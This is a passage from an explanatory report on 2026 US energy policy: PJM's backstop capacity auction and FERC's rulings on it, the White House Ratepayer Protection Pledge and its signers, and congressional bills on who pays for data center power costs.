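Teri Viswanath, an economist at the lender CoBank, told Dlouhy and Malik that a developer can build a data center in 18 months, but a power plant takes five years. PJM's regular auctions sell capacity for one year at a time, so a builder must commit money years before learning what the plant will earn.

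Suppose a company wants to build a 1,000-megawatt plant for $2 billion. At the regular auction price for the year starting in June 2024, about $29 per megawatt-day, the plant would earn about $11 million a year from capacity. At the price for the year starting in June 2027, about $333, it would earn $122 million. The plant would also earn money from selling electricity. But a bank cannot know which capacity price to expect, so it may charge a high interest rate or refuse to lend. A 15-year contract at $400 would bring in $146 million a year, or about $2.2 billion in total.

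The contract moves the risk from the plant's owner to the buyer, who would still pay $400 in 2035 even if the regular price had fallen to $100. Who pays therefore matters more than in a one-year auction.

Investors expected the plan to help companies that build new plants and hurt those that own existing ones. On the day of the announcement, shares of GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, rose 6.1%. Shares of Vistra, Constellation and Talen, three large owners of power plants, fell between 7.5% and 11%.

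The price cap was the easiest part of the plan to carry out. PJM's board had worried that a cap could hide the market's true price and discourage new supply, but PJM asked FERC to extend the existing cap and floor. FERC agreed in April, describing the extension as a temporary way to limit price swings while PJM worked on larger reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). The PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) says the cap and floor have already saved ratepayers $13 billion.

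That is plausible, given the market monitor's estimate for the December 2025 auction alone. But the cap also weakens the regular auction's incentive to build new capacity, which is part of the case for buying that capacity separately.

### How PJM responded

The plan did not bind PJM. Burgum called it "essentially guidance", and its organizers had not invited PJM to the announcement. Kent Chandler, a former chairman of Kentucky's utility commission, said in Law360's *White House Backs State Govs In Push For PJM Changes* that PJM had no obligation to accept the principles. He also said governors had no real authority over their state utility commissions. This was a serious weakness in the plan, because the governors had promised to get those commissions to charge data centers.

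PJM's board published its own plan a few hours after the announcement. *White House, states plunge into power market politics* (Behr, 2026) reported that the board's plan did not directly address the coalition's demands. The two plans still overlapped a good deal. The table draws on *US Data Center Demand* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins for its clients.

| Issue | The White House and governors | PJM's board |
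|---|---|---|
| Special auction | By September 2026, with no further consultation | Start work at once, but consult members on the design |
| Who pays first | Suppliers serving new data centers that have neither bought new capacity nor agreed to cut their use | Staff to consider charging suppliers that are short because of growth in their areas |
| Price cap and floor | Extend to the next two auctions | Ask for comments by January 30 |
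| Demand forecasts | Count only data centers with a firm commitment | Add state reviews and look for duplicate requests |
| Power shortages | No direct proposal | Cut off new large loads that lack their own new generation before other customers |

PJM's rules already allowed a special auction, but only after three regular auctions in a row had fallen short. By January only one had, so PJM needed FERC's permission to hold the special auction sooner.

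David Mills, then PJM's board chair and interim chief executive, told members on January 22 that the coalition's proposal was an unexpected and unprecedented intervention, according to the trade group Advanced Energy United. Yet he seemed to accept the September date. PJM later planned to hold the auction, which it calls a "reliability backstop procurement", in 2027, but then moved it up to September 2026. In May, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September* (Acharya, 2026) quoted PJM's new board chair, Paula Conboy, as saying that waiting "presents a heightened reliability risk".

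### Would the companies be glad to pay?

Ma and Tang had argued that technology companies would love to pay for power because they could not find enough of it. Dlouhy and Malik similarly thought the auction would probably give the companies the large, dependable supply they had been "desperately seeking".

The costs support this argument. PJM later proposed to pay new plants no more than $555 per megawatt-day on average. At that price, capacity for a 1,000-megawatt data center would cost about $203 million a year. OpenAI plans to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of data centers, or about $50 billion per 1,000 megawatts, so the yearly charge would be about 0.4% of the investment. If waiting a year for power cost the owner even a tenth of that investment, the loss would be $5 billion, or about 25 times the yearly charge.

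If the companies are glad to pay, the plan was less of a concession than Trump's "must" suggested, but households would gain just as much from it.

A company willing to pay for electricity next year may not want to pay for a plant that opens in 2032. PJM's terms did not offer data centers an earlier connection in return for paying, and the new capacity would serve the whole region. A company in a hurry would do better to sign a contract directly with a plant developer. The companies' opposition to AEP Ohio's tariff showed that they also care about risk.

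PJM's members proposed a voluntary version in which buyers would sign up for new capacity. It won more than two-thirds of the vote, weighted by type of member. The board rejected it because relying on voluntary sign-ups would not guarantee enough capacity to fill the gap, according to Conboy's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026).

PJM kept a voluntary option alongside the compulsory one. In June it invited data center companies and plant developers to join a matchmaking process, and it expected the first matches in August. Each megawatt of new capacity under a signed contract would reduce the amount PJM had to buy.

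### The shortfall and PJM's July plan

PJM's regular auction for the year starting in June 2028 made the need more urgent. On July 14, 2026, PJM bought 138 gigawatts of capacity, according to *Facing Economic, Capacity and Regulatory Pressures, PJM Offers New Policies* (Jaffe, 2026). This was 6,831 megawatts, or nearly 5%, short of its requirement. The auction was the second in a row to fall short.

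A shortfall of this kind raises the risk of blackouts but does not make them certain. PJM sets the requirement so that a lack of power plants should force it to cut off customers only about once in ten years.

Conboy blamed both plant closures and rising demand. About 15 gigawatts of generation had closed since 2022, and PJM expected new large loads to add about 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038. In its January release, the department had blamed the Biden administration for plant closures, but by Conboy's figures the expected growth in demand is more than four times the capacity that closed.

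On July 31, PJM asked FERC to approve the special purchase. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Only new capacity could take part, and it had to start operating by June 1, 2032. New arrangements that pay customers to cut their use also qualified.
- Contracts would run from June 2028 to May 2043, so a plant that opened later would have a shorter contract.
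- Each winner would receive the price it had offered, not the single clearing price of a regular auction.
- A plant that opened late would owe 20% of its contract price for the capacity it had failed to deliver, and after three years it would lose the contract.

The $555 limit was 71% higher than the July auction's price of $325. The limit applied to the average, so PJM could accept some offers above $555.

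#### What the backstop would add to the regular price

A new plant would also sell its capacity in the regular auctions, and the backstop would make up the difference between the regular price and the contract price. If a plant has a contract for $500 per megawatt-day and the regular price is $325, it receives $325 from the regular market and $175 from the backstop. If the regular price rises to $550, the plant pays back $50.

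A data center would pay the regular price for its own demand, like any other customer. If it also paid the $175, the two payments would cover the full cost of an equal amount of new capacity. If the state instead spread the $175 over all customers, households would help pay for plants that data centers had made necessary.

At the $555 limit, all 6,831 megawatts would cost about $1.38 billion a year. With the regular price at $325, the regular market would cover $810 million of this and the backstop the other $573 million.

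The new plants could also lower the price in PJM's regular auctions. Their owners would have to offer the capacity there at zero, so PJM would accept it before more expensive offers. Every customer would benefit, but only once there was enough new capacity to bring the price below the cap.

### How the charge would reach a data center

PJM cannot send a data center a bill. It deals with the companies that buy wholesale power and sell it to customers, which the industry calls load-serving entities and which may be local utilities or competing suppliers. Under the July plan, the charge would reach customers in three steps:

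1. PJM divides the cost among areas, each served by one local utility. An area's share depends on how much PJM expects demand there to grow between 2026 and 2028, and it stays the same for the whole 15 years.
2. Within each area, PJM divides the cost among the suppliers. The utility that owns the local lines tells PJM how much of the obligation belongs to each supplier's customers.
3. The suppliers recover the money from their customers, under rules that the state controls.

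If the local utility did not assign the obligation, PJM would charge all the suppliers in the area according to their customers' share of peak demand, so households would pay too.

Suppose an area's share is $100 million a year. Data centers account for 20% of its peak demand, households for 35% and other businesses for 45%.

| What the state does | Data centers pay | Households pay | Other businesses pay |
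|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns the whole cost to data centers | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing, so PJM's fallback applies | $20 million | $35 million | $45 million |

The same power plants and auction can thus produce either result, so the governors' promise to use their authority over rates was as important as the auction.

On May 5, PJM's Mills (2026) wrote to remind the governors that if their states had no rules for charging data centers, it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". Mills warned that other consumers might end up paying and that the uncertainty might also provoke protests at FERC. Mills sent copies to all five FERC commissioners and to White House officials. In July, Conboy likewise wrote that "state action will be essential".

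PJM had an interest in making this argument, since it moved the blame for higher bills from PJM to the states. PJM was also correct that the law leaves retail prices to the states.

A state with a separate tariff for data centers, like AEP Ohio's, can assign the charge to that class of customers, but its commission must still decide that the charge belongs there. State commissions often do not set rates for municipal utilities and cooperatives. The July plan would have let some of these utilities opt out if they could not assign the cost to large loads and had written support from the governor, the local regulator and the large customer.

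Because each area's share would be fixed for 15 years, an area would still owe its share if its forecast included data centers that never opened, and its state could not collect the money from them. If a supplier went bankrupt, PJM would divide its unpaid charges among the other participating suppliers, including some in other states. PJM wanted suppliers to post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt of obligation to make this less likely.

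### FERC's September order

PJM had planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21 and announce the winners by December 2. On September 29, FERC stopped the auction from starting.

*PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), published on the grid operator's own news site, PJM Inside Lines, says FERC "largely accepted" the plan and suspended it for five months to settle some issues. In *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, Howland (2026) reported that FERC had "only partially approved" it and had focused on who would pay. The two descriptions are compatible, but PJM's understates the problem. FERC accepted most of the rules for buying capacity but questioned the part that would decide whether households paid for it.

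The administration supported FERC. On October 9, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urged PJM to comply promptly and adopt a revised division of costs. The department had formally argued in the case that large customers should "build, bring, or buy" the capacity they need. By supporting FERC, it endorsed delaying an auction it had wanted by September, because PJM had not settled who would pay.

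### The amended plan

PJM filed a new version on October 29. It now wants to open bidding on March 1, 2027, close it on March 28 and announce the results on May 10. The contracts would still last up to 15 years, and the $555 limit remains.

The most important change is to the first of the three steps. PJM's July formula measured each area's growth by comparing forecasts of its total summer demand. The new version counts only growth in large loads, starting from the actual peak in the summer of 2026. Local utilities must report how much of that growth is firm. An area where demand is rising because of electric cars or new homes would therefore owe less than under the July formula, and an area with many new data centers would owe more.

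PJM also proposed to lower the collateral that suppliers must post and to keep them responsible for their charges if they leave the region. It removed the opt-out for municipal utilities and cooperatives. This spreads the obligation more evenly, but those utilities must find their own way to charge large customers.

The amended plan fits the principle of cost causation better than the original because it directs the cost to the areas where data centers are growing. Households in those areas could still end up paying for the data centers, though. In northern Virginia, which has a great many data centers, only the state's rules can keep the area's larger share of the cost off household bills.

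FERC does not appear to have ruled on the amended plan by early December 2026.

### Why the purchase may shrink to 630 megawatts

PJM will recalculate the 6,831-megawatt shortfall before it buys anything. Howland reported on November 3 that analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, because utilities in the region had lowered their forecasts for large loads.

The shortfall can change this much because it is a small difference between two much larger numbers. PJM needed about 145 gigawatts and bought 138. If the requirement falls by 6.2 gigawatts, or about 4%, the shortfall shrinks by more than 90%. Private contracts for new capacity could reduce it further.

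The lower forecasts may be more accurate. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, and they dropped most of their inquiries to AEP Ohio once it asked for firm commitments. If the data centers left out of the lower forecasts were never going to open, a smaller purchase would save customers from paying until 2043 for plants they did not need.

The amended plan could also lead utilities to underreport future demand. When a utility reports a large load as firm, its area must pay a share of the cost, so the utility has a reason to leave out uncertain projects. If those projects then open, the region will be short of power after PJM has made its one-time purchase.

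At Jefferies' earlier estimate of $2 billion per gigawatt, 630 megawatts of plants would cost about $1.3 billion to build, less than a tenth of the $15 billion the administration had announced. Those plants would fill the gap PJM expects in 2028 but add little toward the 70 gigawatts of growth it expects by 2038.

### FERC's rejection of the plan to cut off data centers first

Besides the auction, PJM's July proposal included a plan to protect existing customers from shortages while new plants were under construction. From June 1, 2027, new large loads that had not brought enough new capacity would have received a lesser service, which PJM called "interim resource adequacy service". When power ran short, local utilities would have told these customers to draw less from the grid before PJM took its usual steps for a possible emergency. A data center with its own generators could have kept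 running.

This might have given companies a stronger reason to build new capacity than the backstop charge did, because data centers that did not bring enough would have risked power interruptions to very expensive equipment. Those that did would have had the same reliable service as everyone else.

The proposal could also have cost households money, because local utilities would have paid data centers to cut their electricity use and states would have decided which customers funded those payments. Conboy noted that states could also decide that data centers had no right to the payments, or the companies could waive them in keeping with the voluntary pledge they had signed in March.

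PJM's board paired this with a change to the regular auctions. Starting with the auction for June 2029, PJM would leave out new large loads beyond those in the July forecast until their owners brought enough new capacity to supply them. In the invented auction described earlier, this would keep the data center's 5 megawatts from raising the price for everyone else. But data centers already in the July forecast would have stayed in the auctions, and in November the market monitor was still asking PJM to remove them.

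On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large loads, including the interim service and the rules for customers bringing their own capacity. FERC found that the curtailment plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, Howland reported. Under the plan, two identical data centers on the same grid could have received different service because one had opened a few months earlier.

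PJM replies that without such a rule, existing customers face a higher risk of blackouts because of demand they did not create. That is a fair argument, but a state could act on it with less legal risk, as Michigan did when it decided that OpenAI's Saline campus would face power cuts before other customers.

Federal law limited both parts of PJM's proposal. PJM could charge suppliers for new plants but could not make the suppliers collect the money from data centers, and FERC would not let PJM decide which retail customers lost power first.

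On November 16, PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland. This could make it easier to pair a data center with a new plant and approve both at once. The review would also be much faster than the eight-year average cited by the National Governors Association, though slower than the 150 days that the governors and the White House had wanted for each study.

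The backstop will not lower bills soon, even if FERC approves it. PJM had planned to choose the new plants before its December 2026 auction but will now choose them at least five months after it. The July rules gave those plants until June 2032 to start operating, two years after the extended price cap expires.

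## The White House's voluntary pledge

The special auction needed approval from PJM and FERC, but technology companies could sign a voluntary pledge without a regulator's approval. By February 10, 2026, the White House had drafted a compact for them to sign. Seven companies signed a revised version, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, on March 4.

### From the draft to the signing

*White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* (Cai, Plautz and Bikales, 2026) described the draft from a copy Politico had obtained. Under the draft, companies would have paid the full cost of the new power plants and transmission upgrades their data centers needed. They would have signed long contracts, so that other customers would not pay if a data center failed, and worked with regulators to keep household rates from rising "in every manner possible".

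The draft covered buildings that companies lease as well as those they own, which would have closed the largest loophole in Microsoft's January plan. It also dealt with water, noise and traffic. Under the draft, companies would have volunteered to let grid operators cut their power when households needed it. In return, the federal government would have supported faster grid connections for new data centers.

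A White House official told Politico that the draft was already out of date. The signed text contains nothing about leased buildings, water, noise or power cuts, and no promises by the government. The White House did not explain the changes, so it is unclear whether the companies asked for them.

On February 24, hours before Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks Vows From Tech Firms to Cover Data Center Costs* (2026) reported that officials were pressing executives to sign "non-binding compacts". The seven companies that signed were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did not sign, and neither did the developers that build many data centers for these companies.

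*Trump admits the hyperscalers 'need some PR help'* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reports that Trump said at the signing that the companies "need some PR help" because people think a new data center will raise electricity prices. "It's not going to happen," he said. In January he had told the companies to pay for their data centers' electricity, and now he was also treating their problem as a public misunderstanding. But data centers had been raising customers' electricity bills in the PJM region since the previous June.

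### The five commitments

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) opens with a promise that companies will pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure "no matter what" and will protect consumers from price increases that data centers cause. The five commitments that follow are narrower.

The first commitment is that companies will "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they need and pay for all of it. The plants must be "new or otherwise additive", so a company can't just contract with an existing plant and leave other buyers short. The text does not define "additive", and a company could argue that the word includes an old plant that would otherwise have closed.

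The pledge also sets no deadline for building power plants. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt data center opens in 2028 and the gas plant its owner is paying for opens in 2032. Until then, the data center buys capacity in the regional market and raises the price by $50 per megawatt-day. If other customers need 10,000 megawatts, they pay an extra $182.5 million a year, or $730 million over the four years. The company would have kept its commitment to build a plant but broken the broader promise to protect consumers.

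Second, companies will pay for all the new power lines and equipment needed to serve their data centers. This includes "adequate" costs for network upgrades, which are improvements elsewhere on the grid that a new customer makes necessary. Those upgrades usually help other customers too, so a company and a utility can easily disagree about what is adequate. After signing the pledge, Microsoft told FERC that the utilities' plan for its Wisconsin campus might make it pay twice for the same equipment.

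Under the third commitment, companies will negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and will pay for the power and infrastructure built for them "whether they use the electricity or not". Read literally, this is stricter than the tariffs that states have adopted. A data center that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 600 would pay for at least 850 under Ohio's tariff but for all 1,000 under the pledge. But the pledge sets no duration, while Ohio's tariff runs for up to 12 years and Michigan's contracts for at least 19. It also requires no collateral, so the commitment is worth little if the company goes bankrupt.

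The fourth commitment is to hire local people and train them. There are no targets, and it has no effect on electricity bills.

Finally, companies will coordinate with grid operators and offer their backup generators "whenever possible" during shortages. This could help prevent blackouts on the few worst days of the year. But planners can't count on generators that might not be available, so the commitment probably won't reduce how much capacity a region has to buy.

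The White House also claimed, in *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), that the pledge "will lower electricity prices" because companies will pay for grid upgrades and sell their surplus power, but the companies promised to add surplus capacity only "where possible". A data center that pays exactly what it costs to serve leaves everyone else's bill unchanged, as in the invented utility example.

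### Comparison with the January promises

| Subject | February draft | Signed pledge | Microsoft in January | OpenAI in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New power plants | Pay 100% | Pay 100% | Ask for rates that cover its costs | May pay, depending on the site |
| New lines and substations | Pay 100% | Pay for all that its data centers require | Pay for those its expansion requires | May pay, depending on the site |
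| Power it reserves but doesn't use | Long contracts | Pay for it | No promise | No promise |
| Data centers that others own | Included | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included at Stargate sites |
| Using less during shortages | Voluntary cuts and backup generators | Backup generators, when possible | No promise | Will work on flexible operation |

The pledge's main addition to Microsoft's earlier commitments was a promise to pay for unused power. The pledge also made OpenAI's commitment firmer, because paying for new generation had previously been only one of several options.

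The pledge is weaker than the January plans on some other points. It contains nothing like Microsoft's promises on property taxes and water, and it offers backup generators where OpenAI had proposed running its campuses flexibly. It also doesn't specify who is responsible at sites that OpenAI shares with other companies, such as Abilene and Saline Township. Oracle and OpenAI both signed, which helps at the sites they share, but each could consider the other responsible for the cost.

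### What Google, Amazon and Meta offered

Before the pledge, some companies argued that they already paid enough. Meta said that it covered all its energy costs. Cai and colleagues reported that a study commissioned by Meta had found that the clean energy projects the company supports add generation without raising other customers' costs. Amazon had made a similar argument based on its study by E3.

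These companies have since pointed to, or received credit for, deals with individual utilities. Energy Secretary Chris Wright credited Google with helping to freeze electricity prices in Georgia for three years. In July, the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) listed several more:

- In Indiana, the utility NiSource's arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, should return at least $1.4 billion to customers over 15 years, or about $93 million a year.
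- In Mississippi, Entergy's agreement with Amazon should bring customers roughly $2 billion in benefits and cover the full cost of new transmission.
- In Louisiana, Meta will pay 100% of the cost of connecting its Richland Parish data center.
- In Georgia, Southern Company is freezing base rates through 2029, which should save a typical household more than $100 a year.

The White House gave no calculations for these figures, and some of the deals cover less than they appear to. The cost of connecting a data center does not necessarily include the cost of the power plants that supply it. A utility that freezes its base rates can usually still raise separate charges for fuel.

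The White House also credited the pledge with DTE's agreements in Michigan, including the one with Oracle, although state regulators approved the Oracle contracts in December 2025, before Trump made his demand. The White House said the technology companies there were covering their full energy and capacity costs. Under DTE's plan, however, all customers help pay for the new substation and transmission upgrades, and the projected savings are disputed in court.

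The list of examples also included Crusoe's 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, which will run entirely on its own gas plant and batteries. That keeps the campus off the public grid, but it also means Crusoe contributes nothing there to the cost of existing lines.

Of the companies that signed in March, Microsoft has come closest to making a promise that outsiders can check, because its proposed Nevada tariff includes binding terms and public accounts. The other companies' deals may be just as good for households, but they are separate contracts with different terms, and utilities often keep such contracts confidential.

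### Enforcing the pledge

Nobody can take a company to a utility commission for breaking the pledge, because the companies made it to the president, not to a regulator. Experts told Boak and Daly that the federal government probably could not enforce it either, since states do most electricity regulation.

Trump signed a proclamation on March 4. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States". Officials can cite that statement when they deal with regulators, but the pledge contains no penalties.

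Lena Moffitt, executive director of Evergreen Action, objected that ratepayers cannot verify whether the companies keep their promises. The pledge does not require companies to publish what they pay, name an auditor or report when their new plants open. A household would need all of that information, plus the cost of serving the data center, to know whether its bill was higher than it should be. In Michigan, even the environmental groups that took the state commission to court could not see the full contracts.

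Drew Maloney, president of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents private utilities, welcomed the pledge. His group said it would help ensure that data centers pay their fair share. Few critics dispute that aim, but the group did not answer Moffitt's point about verification. Its members profit from construction, so they also have an interest in a voluntary agreement that encourages it.

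The institute had argued a month earlier that most areas with data centers were not seeing higher costs, and that well-designed tariffs could even reduce what other customers pay. That is plausible, but the tariffs, rather than the pledge, would then protect those customers. Jill Tauber of the environmental law group Earthjustice similarly called for laws and regulations in place of a pledge "of unclear legal value".

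In July, PBS quoted a critic who said the signers were "simultaneously opposing efforts at the state level" to hold them to their pledge. Oracle's actions lend this charge some support. In June, three months after it signed, its partners in Wisconsin asked regulators to relax the collateral rules for its subsidiary there, and an Oracle vice president provided an affidavit. The charge fits Microsoft less well, since it welcomed Wisconsin's strict tariff and proposed one in Nevada.

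The pledge has had some influence despite being unenforceable. Microsoft cited it in its complaint to FERC about the Wisconsin transmission agreement, and the Department of Energy used its "build, bring, or buy" formula in arguing about PJM's auction. Latitude Media reported that the pledge had complicated the construction of at least one major transmission line whose cost all customers would have shared.

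### The July expansion

On July 23, Trump announced new signers at the headquarters of the Environmental Protection Agency. The Washington Examiner's *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge to prevent data center costs hitting households* reported nearly 200 of them, while the White House reported more than 200. MeriTalk broke the total down into 23 governors, more than 150 sellers of electricity and 29 data center developers. By September the pledge had more than 300 signers, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026).

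Adding utilities and developers made sense because utilities propose the tariffs that technology companies have promised to negotiate, and developers own many of the buildings that the original seven rent. Duke Energy was among the new utilities, according to Webull's *Trump Is Expanding a Pledge That Could Stop AI Data Centers*. Duke had planned to shift the cost of one large customer's discount to its other customers.

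The new signers made a weaker promise than the original seven. In an addendum to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". A governor who signs can support a tariff but usually can't order an independent commission to adopt it.

All 23 governors were Republicans. Only four of them, the governors of Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia, were among the 13 who had joined the administration in January to call for PJM's special auction. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state in the region, did not take part. Wisconsin also did not take part, and its binding rules are stricter than anything the governors agreed to in July.

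#### What "80%" means

The White House says the expanded pledge covers 80% of the electricity delivered to American homes and businesses and protects 263 million people who might get a data center nearby. Coverage jumped when the utilities joined, so the 80% figure most likely measures how much electricity the signers deliver. It does not measure the share of data centers that pay their full costs or the share of customers protected by a tariff.

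A utility with no data centers counts toward the 80% even though it has nothing to change. A utility in PJM counts too, but a capacity auction can still raise its customers' bills despite its promise. For customers of either company, it is more useful to know whether the state has approved binding terms. In August, Latitude Media counted 18 states with a tariff specifically for data centers in effect or approved, nine with Democratic governors and nine with Republican ones.

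### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress wanted to turn these promises into law. Their bills differ in which data centers they cover, which costs they include and whether they require anyone to act.

| Bill | Smallest data center covered | Main requirement | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act (Evans and Castor) | 100 megawatts | States must consider making data centers pay for the upgrades they need | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
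| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | 150 megawatts | FERC must make large users pay for certain transmission upgrades | Introduced in August |
| GRID Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | 20 megawatts | New data centers must use power sources separate from the grid | Sent to committee in February |
| SHIELD Act | Above 75 megawatts | Utilities must recover all costs from a separate class of large customers | Introduced |

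Suppose a 200-megawatt data center needs $400 million in power plants, $100 million in transmission and $20 million in local lines. Under the SHIELD Act, as LegisLetter's *H.R. 7066* summarizes it, the utility would have to collect the whole $520 million from large customers. The Ratepayer Protection Act would require the state only to consider making large customers pay it. Senator Martin Heinrich's bill would require the data center to pay some or all of the $100 million but would not address the cost of power plants.

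The most drastic of the four bills is from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would give existing data centers ten years to find power outside the grid and make operators disclose their electricity use. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026) quoted Trump's January sentence about higher electricity bills and promised to make it true. Taking data centers off the grid would remove them from capacity auctions, which none of the other bills would do, but it would also end their payments toward shared power lines.

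Heinrich's bill would give FERC authority over how very large users connect to interstate transmission, which FERC declined to take over from the states in June. The bill follows the current process for power plants, in which a company must go through a detailed study, pay for the upgrades and put up money to show that it is serious, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act*. Data centers could also choose to pay for larger transmission projects and receive service on them in return. The bill would largely exclude Texas because most of the state has its own grid.

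#### The vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act

Only the Ratepayer Protection Act, sponsored by Representatives Gabe Evans, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, came close to passing. It would amend a 1978 law under which state commissions must consider certain standards but may reject them. According to PolicyRisk, the proposed standard would require a data center to pay the full extra cost of the upgrades it needs, provide money or guarantees before work starts, and keep paying if it leaves. States would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to decide. States that had already considered a similar standard would not have to do so again.

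A House committee approved the bill 52-0 on July 21, according to Power Magazine's *Ratepayer Protection Act*. The committee had narrowed it to data centers, which led steelmakers and other large users to drop their objections. The data center industry opposed the late changes, Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. The full House passed the bill 417-3 on September 16.

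The voluntary ratepayer protection bill failed in the Senate twice in September. On September 17, Senator Heinrich blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote. On September 30, senators voted 57-43 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted with the Republicans.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers pay by law. John Thune, the Republican leader, thought Democrats simply wanted to deny Republicans a win before the election. Both had some grounds, since the bill would not have required any state to change its rates, and nearly every House Democrat had voted for it. Senator Jon Husted, who led the effort to pass it, was also running for reelection in Ohio against a Democrat who attacked his past support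 for data centers.

The bill would have had a modest effect. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, valued it more as a sign of bipartisan support than for what it would do. It could have mattered most in states without a data center tariff, whose commissions would have had to examine the question and decide it. Husted greatly exaggerated in calling it the only available way to lower electricity prices, because the bill concerns who pays for new equipment.

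The bill does not appear to have moved since September. All four bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### Voters' response

The pledge had not made data centers popular by late August, when 65% of 1,000 people polled by the University of Massachusetts at Amherst said they would oppose an AI data center in their own community. Opposition was 76% among Democrats, 71% among independents and 52% among Republicans, Roll Call reported. The sample included only a few hundred Republicans, so the poll can't establish that most of them were opposed, but it shows that opposition extended well into Trump's own party.

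The poll did not test the pledge. People may oppose a nearby data center because of noise, water or the loss of farmland, and a promise about electricity bills would not change their minds. Without results for the same question from before March, there is also no way to tell whether the pledge reduced opposition.

Hawley had warned his colleagues that voters wanted protection from higher energy costs. If Congress did not get the message, he told E&E News, "voters will make sure we get it." In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that they blamed on data centers.

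The election result does not measure support for the pledge. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Republicans had also campaigned on protecting ratepayers, so a vote against them could reflect anger about data centers, doubts about a voluntary solution or something else.

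The election could still determine which bill advances. Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, said in August that his bill would be a top priority if he became its chair (Siegel, 2026, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). "Pledges are great, but show me the reality," he said. Democrats take control in January, but Heinrich's bill would still need Trump's signature and most likely some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.
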